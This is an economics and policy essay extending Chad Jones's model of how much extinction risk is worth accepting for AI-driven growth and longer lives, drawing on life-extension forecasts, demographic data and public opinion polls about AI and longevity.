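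This result depends heavily on people not yet born. A population without births can have a negative r only if its members care more about later years than about the present. A negative r is more natural for a planner who also counts future births, for example with a birth rate of 1% and a time preference of 0.55%. After the launch, births would exceed deaths by 0.5% of the population every year, forever. People alive at the launch would account for less than 5% of the welfare in the future with AI. If the planner counted only them and kept the same time preference, the cut-off would be about 36%.

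Jones anticipates the worry about endless population growth and gives a second example without such growth. In it, the same number of people are born each year, everyone lives for a fixed time, and nobody discounts the future. Doubling lifespans doubles the number of people alive, and a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% risk to achieve that. So the cut-off can be high without endless population growth, though 50% is far below 91%. Living people with no time preference would accept the same risk for themselves, since each of them risks one lifetime to get two.

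Houlden describes a version of the model in which people discount their own later years at one rate and the planner discounts later generations at another. If people discount their own lives at 1%, an AI that brings infinite wealth and doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200 justifies a risk of about 25%. Each life grows from 50 discounted years to 67. Because that proportion is the same for every generation, giving more weight to later generations has little effect.

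### What happens if AI changes the number of people

In *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model*, the blogger harsimony questions Jones's assumption of a fixed birth rate. Harsimony argues that if AI can double lifespans and produce infinite growth, it could surely change how many children people have, and so lets AI raise population growth from 1% to 2% a year. In Jones's framework, where twice as many people means twice as much welfare, this raises the accepted risk from 30% to 52%. With fast enough population growth, the planner would accept almost certain extinction.

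Harsimony regards this as a flaw and tries functions in which each additional person adds less to total welfare. If welfare rises with the logarithm of population, the accepted risk is 36%. A more steeply curved function lowers it to 8%. The choice of function has no obvious empirical basis, so the planner's answer could fall almost anywhere in this range. The choice doesn't affect the calculation for people already alive, because AI can't increase their number.

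Harsimony also worries about repeated decisions. A society that accepted a 29% risk twice would have only about a 50% chance of surviving both. But it would have less reason to accept the second risk, because after the first launch people would be richer and have longer lives to lose. With γ at 2 and a time preference of 1%, halving mortality again, to 0.25%, would justify a further risk of only 17%.

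In Jones's model, the total risk people accept over several launches can't exceed the most they would accept to get all the benefits at once, provided that the launches come close together and people judge each one correctly. Even if AI abolished ordinary death and made everyone infinitely rich, people alive today with a 1% time preference would accept a total risk of at most 54%. The total could exceed this limit if companies exaggerate the benefits of each new system or underestimate its danger.

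### Who gets the longer lives, and what else extinction destroys

In a LessWrong discussion, *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*, one participant thought it naive to assume that AI would benefit everyone equally. Suppose that everyone gets richer but only half the population lives longer. With γ at 2, the half that lives longer would accept a 29% risk and the other half only 4.9%. A planner who averaged their welfare would accept 18.7%, exposing the second half to nearly four times the risk they would choose. People who don't expect to live longer have good reason to object, since extinction would kill them too.

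The 18.7% figure also applies if everyone has a 50% chance of longer life, because nobody knows which half they will be in. In that case, the whole population would accept that risk.

Another participant asked whether extinction should carry a penalty beyond everyone's welfare falling to zero. Suppose that people see the end of humanity as a further loss, as bad for them as losing their own remaining life. The condition for launching becomes

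(1 − δ) · 458 − δ · 325 > 325,

and the cut-off falls from 29% to 17%.

Caring about others doesn't always lower the highest risk a person would accept. A mother who cares about her children as much as herself would be risking their lives too, but they could also live longer. If they have as much to gain as she does, her cut-off stays the same. It falls if she cares about something that longer life can't make up for, such as having descendants or humanity continuing. Growiec and Prettner argue that evolution may have made people more averse to dangers that threaten everyone at once, because a gene can survive the deaths of individuals who carry it if their relatives live on, but it can't survive extinction.

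One complaint in the same discussion is that the mathematics adds nothing to a point Jones could have made in words, because so many of the inputs are guesses. This is a fair criticism of any single cut-off. But without the formula, it would be hard to see that the case for accepting risk barely depends on γ once AI lengthens life, or that doubling the VSL lowers the 29% by only two points.

A cut-off is easier to calculate than to compare with the actual danger, because nobody knows the danger precisely. Lashkari suggests allowing for ambiguity aversion, which means judging a choice by the worst of the probabilities that seem plausible. Suppose experts put the extinction risk anywhere between 5% and 40%. Under Jones's 29% cut-off, someone who uses the midpoint, 22.5%, should launch AI, but someone who uses the worst case, 40%, should not.

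## Whether AI could lengthen the lives of people now alive

Jones gets his 29% cut-off by assuming that AI will halve mortality. His evidence for this is only suggestive. AI already helps with protein folding, drug discovery and reading medical images, and he thinks an AI that could raise economic growth to 10% a year would surely reduce mortality too. Amodei and Bostrom have made much larger claims about how far AI could extend human lifespans.

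### Living to 150, or for 1,400 years

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He thinks a shortage of talent holds biology back, because a few people make most of the important discoveries, many of which could have come sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, a natural system in bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool.

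Amodei expects this progress to include a fall of at least 95% in cancer deaths and a doubling of the human lifespan to 150. People might then reach "escape velocity", where medicine adds years to their lives faster than they use them up. The longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey set out this idea in *Escape Velocity* (2004). Amodei says there is no guarantee that escape velocity is biologically possible, and that he didn't use a rigorous method to make his predictions.

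He argues for the doubling partly by extrapolating from the past. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century, so he considers another doubling "on trend" for a century of progress. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* reported that he stated this assumption at Davos in January 2025, saying that if ordinary science would double lifespans in 100 years, AI might do it in five to ten.

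Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would go further and make people biologically young again. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have a 0.05% to 0.08% chance of dying each year. If everyone's risk stayed at 0.07% forever, the average person would live another

1 / 0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years.

Bostrom compares a life expectancy of 1,400 years, from a range of 1,250 to 2,000, with the 40 years an average person now has left. He finds that launching superintelligence raises life expectancy if the extinction risk is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. He calls this conservative, because most of the deaths this estimate still allows for come from accidents and other external causes that superintelligence might also prevent. If medicine did not slow ageing and people gained only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

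### Why curing a disease adds only a few years

The risk of death rises roughly exponentially with age. In the American life table in *Increases in United States life expectancy through reductions in injury-related death*, an 84-year-old has a 7.5% chance of dying within a year, and an 85-year-old an 8.4% chance. Both are more than 100 times Bostrom's 0.07%. An 84-year-old who is saved from a heart attack still faces cancer, dementia, infections and falls, all of which get more dangerous every year. The demographer Jay Olshansky compares this to a game of Whac-a-Mole. In ZME Science's account of the comparison, the moles come up faster the longer people live.

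Because adult death rates double roughly every eight years of age, removing a share s of deaths at every age adds about

8 × log₂(1 / (1 − s)) years.

| Fall in death rates at every age | Years gained |
|---|---|
| 22% | 2.9 |
| 31% | 4.3 |
| 50% | 8 |
| 90% | 27 |
| 97% | 40 |

The first two rows correspond roughly to cancer and heart disease. According to *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001*, Americans had a 22% chance of dying of cancer and a 31% chance of dying of heart disease, and eliminating heart disease would have added almost four years to life expectancy at birth. The rule of thumb gives a similar gain for heart disease.

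Even a few extra years of life per person can be worth a great deal in total. *Eliminating Cancer Deaths Generate $186 Trillion Total Economic Benefits Over 35-Year Period* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, describes a recent estimate of the gains from ending cancer deaths in the United States by 2030. Americans would gain 380 million years of life over the following 35 years, or only about 1.1 years for each person now living in the country.

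With an equal percentage cut in death rates at every age, medicine would need a cut of about 97% to double a 40-year-old's remaining life from 40 years to 80. Medicine could instead change how fast the risk of death rises with age. An American aged 40 has roughly a 0.2% chance of dying within a year, so if that risk never rose, they would live another 500 years on average. Stopping ageing would do much less for someone who is already old. An 84-year-old would have about 13 years left instead of seven. Only therapies that reverse ageing could give that person anything like Bostrom's 1,400 years.

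### What a century of ordinary progress would bring

In 2024, Olshansky and colleagues argued in *Nature Aging* that radical life extension is implausible this century. They studied nine of the world's longest-lived populations and the United States, and found that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, from the longevity advocacy group Lifespan.io, reports their figures. Raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would require a 9.5% fall in their death rates, and raising women's from 88 to 89 would require a 20.3% fall. A life expectancy of 110 would require eliminating most of today's major causes of death. On average across these populations, about 5% of girls and 2% of boys born recently are expected to reach 100.

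These figures apply the death rates of one period to a whole lifetime, so they leave out later medical progress. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) instead forecasts how long people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries will live. For people born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy rose by about 0.46 years with each year of birth. For the later group, six forecasting methods give gains of 0.20 to 0.29 years, and life expectancy stays below 100 for every birth year.

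Their explanation gives a reason to doubt that Amodei's trend will continue. In Switzerland, more than half of the slowdown comes from deaths before age five, which had already become so rare that preventing more of them could add little to life expectancy. Much of the 20th century's doubling came from saving children, and that gain can't be repeated. Amodei acknowledges the biological difference but expects scientists to find another way to continue the trend.

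If life expectancy rises by 0.20 to 0.29 years with each successive birth year, a century of progress would add 20 to 29 years, well short of the 75 needed to double it. So Amodei's "compressed" century would double lifespans only if it included treatments for ageing that work much better than anything in the recent record.

For a 40-year-old with a 1% time preference and a constant quality of life, gaining 20 to 29 years on top of the 40 they have left would still justify a risk of about 27% to 34%. That is an upper estimate, since they would get some of this medical progress without AI. Even so, a cut-off close to Jones's 29% doesn't require a cure for ageing if AI can deliver a century's worth of ordinary medical progress while that person is still young enough to benefit.

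Forecasts based on past death rates can't predict a breakthrough. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (2026) reports that many experts in the 1960s thought death rates could fall little further, shortly before better prevention and treatment of heart disease proved them wrong. People have also repeatedly outlived proposed limits on the human lifespan.

Olshansky's critics accept most of his data. De Grey agrees that lifespans won't rise by more than another decade without fundamental breakthroughs against ageing, but objects that the paper gives no reason to call such breakthroughs implausible. The biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky in 2000 that the first person to live to 150 had already been born. Both agreed that this would take a breakthrough in treating ageing, probably by the middle of this century, and Austad says the new paper doesn't affect the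 bet. They disagree about whether that breakthrough will come, which demographic data can't settle.

### Treatments for ageing, and how long it takes to test them

Biologists can already slow ageing in some animals. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* (2025) describes how silencing a single gene nearly doubled the lifespan of a worm, and how resetting the chemical marks that control gene activity extended the remaining lives of old animals. Amodei writes that some drugs have lengthened the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%. But worms live for weeks and rats for years, and a treatment that works in them may do much less in humans, who already live for about 80 years.

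None of this had reached patients on any scale by October 2024, as the advocacy site Fight Aging! acknowledged, though it argued that radical life extension was still a good bet this century. AI-designed drugs have reached human trials, but mostly for particular diseases. One of the best known is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for a fatal lung-scarring disease. In results published in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained lung capacity, but with only 71 patients over 12 weeks, the trial was far too small and short to show whether they would live longer.

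Amodei thinks trials would slow AI-driven medicine less than most people expect. He argues that trials are large and slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, and that regulators approved Covid-19 vaccines in nine months because the benefit was obvious. He thinks a very effective drug could complete the whole process in about a year. Bostrom is less hopeful about systems just short of general human-level AI, because he expects trials and the time needed to reach patients around the world to prevent a quick fall in death rates.

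The length of a trial would depend heavily on whom the treatment helps. Suppose researchers gave 1,000 people aged 84 a drug that halves mortality and compared them with 1,000 untreated people of the same age. After a year, about 75 of the untreated people and 37 of the treated people would have died, a difference too large to be explained by chance. In a trial of the same size with 40-year-olds, about two untreated people and one treated person would have died. Researchers could therefore recognize a powerful treatment for old people quickly, but they might need decades to show that a treatment slows ageing from middle age.

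Amodei thinks reliable biomarkers of ageing, meaning measurements that show how fast a body is ageing, may be the most important thing still missing, because they would let researchers test treatments without waiting for people to die. Researchers would still have to show that improving these measurements lengthens life. Amodei admits that scientists might double the human lifespan within ten years and not know it yet. Confirming Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years would take centuries.

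Treatments would also come too late to fully cure some people alive now. Amodei thinks doctors may eventually prevent Alzheimer's disease with fairly simple treatments but may find it very hard to reverse existing damage.

### Would it take superintelligence?

If less dangerous AI could lengthen life nearly as much, people would have much less reason to accept a risk of extinction. The usual example of less dangerous AI is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It solved a problem that researchers had failed to solve in decades of work, and it can't do anything outside its field.

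Amodei calls AlphaFold a "narrow tool in a narrow domain" and treats it as a preview of what general systems could do across biology. He uses "powerful AI" to mean something closer to a tireless scientist, which could choose and direct experiments and design new specialized tools. Such a system seems more necessary for understanding ageing than it was for protein folding, because ageing involves many processes at once and nobody has a complete list of them.

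His own reasoning, though, suggests that superintelligence might add less than one would think. He doubts that AI, however clever, could fit a century of biology into a single year, because experiments take time and some can't start until others finish. If experiments on cells, animals and patients limit the pace of research, many copies of a system as capable as a good human scientist might achieve much of what a superintelligence could. But such a system would be more general than AlphaFold and might carry a good part of the danger. Specialized systems have risks too, and Bostrom mentions that they could spread the ability to make new biological weapons.

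Bostrom accepts that specialized AI or ordinary medicine could in principle produce effective anti-ageing treatments first, though he finds this more plausible if advanced AI is still several decades away. The prospect of such treatments would greatly weaken the case for hurrying. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for a safer superintelligence with about the same risk of death they now face in less than ten years.

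### How doubt changes the acceptable risk

Uncertainty about longer life fits easily into Jones's formula. With γ at 2, welfare is 325 without AI, 341.7 if AI only speeds up growth, and 458 if it also halves mortality. If longer life has probability p, provided that humanity survives, the cut-off is

δ* = 1 − 325 / [p · 458 + (1 − p) · 341.7].

If AI has a 20% chance of halving mortality, the highest acceptable extinction risk is about 11%. With a 50% chance, it rises to about 19%. Someone who thinks the extinction risk is 10% should go ahead only if they think AI has at least a 17% chance of halving mortality. If they think the risk is 20%, that chance would need to be at least 56%.

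This calculation assumes that nothing else would halve mortality. In the last two columns of the next table, medicine without superintelligence has some chance of halving it at the same date, with economic growth staying at 2%.

| Chance that superintelligence halves mortality | Cut-off if nothing else could | Cut-off if other medicine is half as likely to | Cut-off if other medicine is equally likely to |
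|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 20% | 11% | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 19% | 12% | 4.6% |
| 80% | 25% | 15% | 4.4% |
| 100% | 29% | 17% | 4.3% |

In the last column, becoming more confident about longevity slightly lowers the acceptable risk, because people would have longer lives to lose and wouldn't need superintelligence to get them. If other medicine arrived later, the acceptable risk would be between the values in the columns. A 40-year-old would probably still be alive if it took 20 years, but most 84-year-olds would not.

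Jones notes that the AI most likely to transform living standards is also the most likely to pose an existential risk. The same may be true of AI that could lengthen lives. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is powerful enough either to kill everyone or to halve mortality, and that otherwise it only speeds up growth. Extinction would then happen only in cases where AI could have halved mortality, so the highest total risk worth accepting would fall from 11% to 8.7%.

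If people lived as much longer as Bostrom assumes, the effect of doubt about rejuvenation would depend almost entirely on their time preference. The table below uses his figures of 40 and 1,400 years and assumes that quality of life is constant and that people gain nothing if rejuvenation fails.

| Chance of a 1,400-year life | No time preference | 1% a year | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
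| 10% | 77% | 18% | 7.3% |
| 50% | 94% | 53% | 28% |
| 100% | 97% | 69% | 44% |

Someone who values every future year equally would accept a one-in-four risk of extinction for a 1% chance of living 1,400 years. Few people would take that gamble, and the calculation depends on a probability that nobody can estimate well. For someone with a time preference of 3%, the same 1% chance justifies a risk of less than 1%, and even a 50% chance justifies a risk of only 28%.

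## What people alive today say they want

Jones discounts a person's 150th year only because it comes later, and Bostrom's simplest calculation counts all 1,400 years in full. Both assign these values without asking people what they want. Pollsters and psychologists have asked, but their questions rarely match the choice in the models, and small changes in wording can turn a minority into a majority.

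### How long people want to live

In September 2025, Pew Research Center asked 8,750 American adults what age they would choose to live to. The average answer was 91 (*On average, Americans want to live until they're 91*, 2025). About 29% wanted to reach 100, and 16% chose an age below 80.

Suppose a 40-year-old expects to reach 80 and, taking this average literally, puts no value on any year after 91. Medicine could then offer at most 11 extra years that this person values. If quality of life stayed constant, those years would justify an extinction risk of up to 22% for someone with no time preference, or 17% for someone who discounts at Jones's 1% a year. Both are well below Jones's 29%, but still high.

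People elsewhere have given lower answers. *How Long Would You Like to Live?* cites a 2018 internet survey of 1,500 Japanese people whose average desired lifespan was 77.1 years, below the life expectancy of both Japanese men and women. People who wanted shorter lives tended to worry about illness, money, isolation and losing their independence. *To Live or Die* reports that only 25.8% of 715 university students in Austria, Norway, Poland and Russia wanted to reach 100.

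These questions didn't tell people how healthy they would be. *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public* (Donner, Fortney and colleagues, 2016) found that people wanted to live much longer if they were promised good health. Without that promise, 65.3% of respondents wanted to live no longer than 85. When the researchers promised continued physical and mental health, 79.7% wanted to live beyond 120 and 53.1% wanted to live indefinitely, according to the summary in *Bridging expectations and science*.

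Other wordings give answers between these extremes. In 2013, Pew Research Center found that 56% of Americans would not want treatments that let them live to 120, although 68% thought most other people would. Futurism describes a survey of about 900 American adults in which 33% would take a pill to live forever at their current age, 42% would not, and the rest were unsure. But in *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (McKeever, 2026), 61% of 1,000 American adults said they would pause their biological age if they could. The word "forever" may put people off more than the prospect of staying young attracts them.

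Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would restore youthful health, so Donner's question with the health guarantee best matches his scenario. If AI only prolongs old age, the Pew and Japanese answers are a better guide.

People may also change their minds as they approach death. In McKeever's survey, 64% would accept a shorter life if it guaranteed freedom from physical and mental decline. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. A year later, the survivors were willing to give up even less. The two questions differ, but healthy people may well underestimate how much they would value life when old and sick.

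Wanting a longer life doesn't show how much someone would risk for it. McKeever's respondents picked what they would give up for a safe treatment that added ten healthy years. Only a third picked alcohol and 15% picked their favorite food, while nearly a fifth would give up nothing. Jones values a year of life at $250,000, which makes ten years worth $2.5 million. Either his figure is far too high for these people or they didn't treat the question as a serious trade. The second seems more likely, because people often accept greater inconveniences for smaller benefits.

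Other questions in the same survey were more closely related to risk. A little over half of respondents said they would try at least one emerging longevity treatment if early human trials were very successful. But after hearing about dangers such as cancer, 48% wanted trials to proceed only with extreme caution, and 13% wanted them to proceed rapidly.

### Is extinction worse than the deaths?

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. People who ranked these in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The second difference is only 20% of humanity dying, but it includes the loss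 of humanity's future, so someone who picks it as greater thinks extinction is uniquely bad.

Most people picked the first difference. The researchers gave other groups different versions of the question.

| What respondents considered | British sample | American sample | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes alone | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras dying instead of humans | 44% | 35% | not asked |
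| People becoming sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| A reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| A utopian future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The percentages are the shares of participants who thought extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and his colleagues think people focus on the victims and overlook the long term unless something reminds them of it. Most of a separate group of 71 people devoted to reducing existential risk found extinction uniquely bad.

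A person who picks the first difference could still think the end of humanity is much worse than the deaths alone. If the deaths of everyone alive count as a loss of 1, and humanity ending adds a further loss of E, the first difference is 0.8 and the second is 0.2 + E. The second is greater only if E is more than 0.6. A respondent with E at 0.5 would pick the first difference and look indifferent to humanity's future, even though they think extinction is 50% worse than the deaths alone.

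In Jones's model, with γ at 2 and longer life, treating the end of humanity as an extra loss equal to 0.6 of a person's own remaining life lowers the cut-off from 29% to 20%. So if people otherwise had the preferences in that model, those who picked the first difference would have cut-offs from 20% to 29%, and those who picked the second would have cut-offs below 20%.

The utopia version is less relevant to a choice between launching AI now and never launching it, because a launch that killed everyone would destroy only an ordinary future. It becomes relevant if waiting would make AI safe, because an early launch that killed everyone would then also destroy the chance of a very good future.

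### What people would give up for later generations

In another study, Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether work to reduce the risk of extinction deserves funding more than education, health care and social security do. The average answer was 5.43 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 means much more important, although 22% of the sample didn't call human extinction bad. Taken at face value, the average would justify a bigger budget than almost any economist has proposed, but the question included no amount, and nobody had to accept a worse school or a smaller pension.

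Respondents were close to neutral on whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, with an average score of 4.45 out of 7. This gives little support to the idea that extinction would be bad mainly because it would prevent happy people from being born.

People may prefer longer lives to more lives. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes an unpublished survey of 198 members of the British public, in which 69% preferred a population of 2 million living for 100 years to one of 64 million living for 75. The larger population would live 24 times as many years, so a planner who adds up welfare, as Jones's does, would strongly prefer it. The preference began to reverse once people were already living to 150, though the sample is too small for the exact point to mean much. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that people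 alive today share the values behind Jones's 91% cut-off, which depends heavily on a growing population.

Only 20% of McKeever's respondents accepted stricter limits on having children in exchange for lifespans beyond 120, and the same share accepted higher taxes. A quarter said no tradeoff would be acceptable. It isn't clear how many refused the limits for the sake of future people and how many wanted to have children themselves.

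Critics and defenders of Bostrom's paper have argued online about whether people's behavior shows that they care about future generations. One critic pointed to plans for storing nuclear waste for hundreds of years, and predicted that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if all living people had happy lives. Others replied that birth rates are falling, carbon emissions keep rising, and governments leave large debts to their successors.

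Schubert's sterility question resembles the critic's example. More than 80% of people in both countries ranked universal sterility as the worst outcome, so most seem to care whether humanity continues. But neither the ranking nor the behavior the two sides cite measures how much people would pay, so neither shows whether the $5 a year that Shulman and Thornley assume is accurate.

### What people want done about AI

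Most Americans say AI is developing too fast. In an Associated Press-NORC poll from late September 2026, 64% thought so, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported a similar result from a February poll, in which 63% said too quickly and 2% too slowly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans want to slow development but not stop it, and that most worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

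Some of this support depends on how the question is worded. In April 2023, the research organization Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults about a pause on some kinds of AI research. Its wording was more neutral than YouGov's, and it found 51% support, compared with 58% to 61% for YouGov's versions. In a Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters chose careful development to manage risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The question didn't say how long careful development would take, which made that option easier to choose.

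None of these answers gives the highest risk people would accept, since someone who would accept AI's present danger could still want to slow development to reduce that danger. Other people want a slower pace for reasons unrelated to extinction. A Minnesota truck driver told the Los Angeles Times that his greatest concern was job losses, including his own.

Many people also doubt the benefits that the models assume. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that more American adults expect AI to have a negative effect on them personally than a positive one. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found Americans divided about AI's effect on health care, where Bostrom expects the greatest gains. People with these doubts could have exactly the preferences Jones gives them and still reject his gamble, because they don't think they would get the longer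 life.

Beliefs about the danger vary even more. AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to one question about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience of a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median answer between 40% and 60% to a very similar question. That audience chose to attend, so it doesn't represent the public.

People also differ in their attitudes to risk. *Support for AI Development* (2024) asked people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and found that those with higher ratings agreed more strongly that AI development should continue. An analysis based on one representative person, with a single cut-off for acceptable risk, leaves out this variation.

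Pollsters seem not to have asked a representative sample what risk of extinction they would accept in exchange for AI's benefits. The website *Should we build ASI* (artificial superintelligence) asks a similar question. Visitors vote on a system with a 90% chance of bringing utopia, including the end of all disease and lives as long as people want, and a 10% chance of killing everyone. Because visitors choose to take part, their votes can't show what the public thinks. But the question would be a good model for a representative survey, especially if researchers varied the 10% and added a third option of waiting until the system is safer.

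### The same offer at 20 and at 80

American life tables give a 20-year-old about 59 more years, on average, and an 80-year-old about nine. Suppose that AI offers both of them either 20 extra healthy years or Bostrom's 1,400-year life expectancy, and that quality of life stays the same. The highest acceptable risk is

1 − (years left without AI ÷ years left with AI),

with later years discounted if the person has a time preference.

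| Offer | Time preference | Cut-off at age 20 | Cut-off at age 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 extra years | 0% | 25% | 69% |
| 20 extra years | 1% | 18% | 66% |
| 20 extra years | 3% | 8.5% | 59% |
| 1,400-year life | 0% | 96% | 99% |
| 1,400-year life | 1% | 52% | 91% |
| 1,400-year life | 3% | 15% | 76% |

If both discount future years at 3% a year, the 80-year-old would accept about seven times as much risk as the 20-year-old for the 20 extra years, and five times as much for the 1,400-year life. They would accept nearly the same risk only if both counted every future year equally and the gain in lifespan were enormous.

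Serious illness, like old age, raises the risk a person would accept. A 40-year-old with two years to live would accept a risk of up to 91% for a cure and 20 more years, while a healthy person of the same age, with 40 years left, would accept at most 33%.

Bostrom thinks poor people also have reason to want AI sooner, because they have more to gain from a higher standard of living and fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations. But this assumes that they would share in the gains. In 2013, two-thirds of Americans expected that only the wealthy would have access to treatments that greatly extend life (Nature World News, 2013). If someone with 40 years left has only a 10% chance of receiving the 20 extra years, their cut-off is just under 5%. Poor people could therefore have the most reason to accept the risk or the least, depending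 on whether they would get the treatments.

The polls show little sign of such a large conflict between old and young. In the September AP-NORC poll, 70% of people under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 or over (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). Bostrom's argument predicts a difference in this direction, but most older people still wanted a slower pace. In a YouGov (2026) poll, the difference went the other way, with 28% of adults under 45 content with the pace, compared with 18% of older adults. Bostrom warns that stated preferences may not follow self-interest, since people can disagree about the facts or care about others. Most 80-year-olds may also never have considered that AI might make them young again, or may not believe it.

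### Parents, grandchildren and humanity

The 80-year-old's cut-off falls from 69% to 37% if they care about a 20-year-old grandchild as much as themselves. This assumes that AI would give each of them 20 extra years and that they value later years as much as earlier ones. Together they would have 68 years left without AI and 108 with it. If the grandchild cares about the grandparent just as much, the grandchild's cut-off rises from 25% to 37%.

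As Bostrom argued, love for parents and grandparents has the opposite effect to love for children, so here grandparent and grandchild agree on a cut-off. The effects don't quite cancel out, and the shared cut-off is below 47%, the average of their separate cut-offs, because the grandchild has many more years at stake.

People who want their culture to survive, or want there to be people in 500 years, have an extra reason to fear extinction but no similar reason to hurry AI development. The online critic of Bostrom's paper argued that, by reasoning that leaves out this concern, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and that humanity might not have survived if they had.

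That objection is strongest against people who don't discount later years of life, because those who do would risk much less for a tiny chance of a very long life. But most people in any generation would probably have refused such a gamble, partly because of their hopes for their descendants, and those hopes are preferences of people alive at the time. A defender of the paper replied that governments give little weight to people not yet conceived. They do, but a government can put its current citizens first and still care whether anyone comes after them.

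People also care about who makes the decision. About 8 in 10 American adults said in the AP-NORC poll that it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Voters in the Fox News poll were split over who should oversee AI, with 28% choosing the industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. A selfish model gives the same cut-off whether a parliament or a company's chief executive decides, but someone might accept a 5% risk after a public vote and be outraged if a company imposed the same risk in secret.

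### What an average can justify

Suppose a society has equal numbers of 20-year-olds and 80-year-olds, and AI carries a 30% risk of extinction but would give everyone 20 extra years if they survive. Going ahead raises average remaining life expectancy from 34 years to 37.8. For the old it rises from 9 years to 20.3, while for the young it falls from 59 to 55.3. Going ahead is therefore an improvement on average, although the young half of the population would refuse it.

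Economists often ask whether the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. On Jones's curve, the young would need their consumption to rise permanently by about 67% with γ at 2, or about 49% with γ at 1, to make up for the lost years. The old might struggle to pay that, but AI could provide it through economic growth if the gains were widely shared. Society would have to guarantee the young their share before the launch, because they can't bargain over it afterward. It would also have to offer them more than the growth they expect without AI. Money is unlikely to satisfy people who object because they want humanity to continue.

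Majority rule wouldn't protect the young either. If people stood to gain 20 extra years and had no time preference, anyone with less than about 47 years left would accept a 30% risk. In the United States, that means nearly everyone over 33. They would easily outvote younger adults. Children, who would have the most years to lose, couldn't vote.

Democracies impose some risk of death on people who object, for example by allowing cars and power plants. Those risks are small, and most people who bear them also benefit from others accepting them. Exposing everyone to a 30% chance of death because a majority favors it is very different. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery, but a patient who consents to surgery risks only their own life, and a launch would also endanger people who hadn't consented.

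Waiting for everyone's consent before launching AI would also impose deaths on people who didn't choose to wait. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day includes many people who would have accepted the risk of launching. Suppose that waiting ten years would lower the extinction risk from 20% to 10%, and that AI would then offer rejuvenation. A 20-year-old's chance of surviving to receive it would rise from 80% to about 89%. An 80-year-old's chance would fall from 80% to 36%, because they have only roughly a 40% chance of living ten more years.

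One answer is that an 80-year-old who dies during a delay dies of ageing, whereas the people who launched AI would have killed a 20-year-old who died because of it. Many people think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and the law usually treats it that way. A society can also end a delay that proves to be a mistake, but it can't reverse extinction. Neither point helps the 80-year-old, whose death is just as final. The number of deaths caused by delay also depends on how many AI would have prevented, and nobody could have saved all 170,000 people on the day of the launch.

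If consent means everyone has a veto, it rules out both launching and waiting, so it can't decide between them. It is still a reason to look for ways to help the old and the sick without putting everyone else at risk. An 80-year-old can agree to try an experimental drug without endangering any 20-year-old, and more than half of McKeever's respondents said they might try one.

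## When the same preferences support both caution and risk

A person can want AI for the longer life it might bring and still want to pay a lot to make it safer. Jones's two results are compatible because one is about whether to go ahead with AI and the other is about how much to spend on safety once AI is coming. A population facing a 1% risk should go ahead, since 1% is far below the 29% cut-off and also below the 4.9% cut-off that applies when AI only speeds up growth. By Jones's equation, it should also spend 15.8% of GDP a year on safety.

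Counting all ten years of lost consumption reduces that 15.8% to zero, but the two answers are still compatible at higher risks. In the next table, γ is 2 and the last column counts all ten years.

| Extinction risk | Go ahead if AI only speeds up growth? | Go ahead if AI also halves mortality? | Best share of GDP for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Yes | Yes | 0% |
| 3% | Yes | Yes | 2.7% |
| 10% | No | Yes | 15.8% |
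| 30% | No | No | 27.4% |

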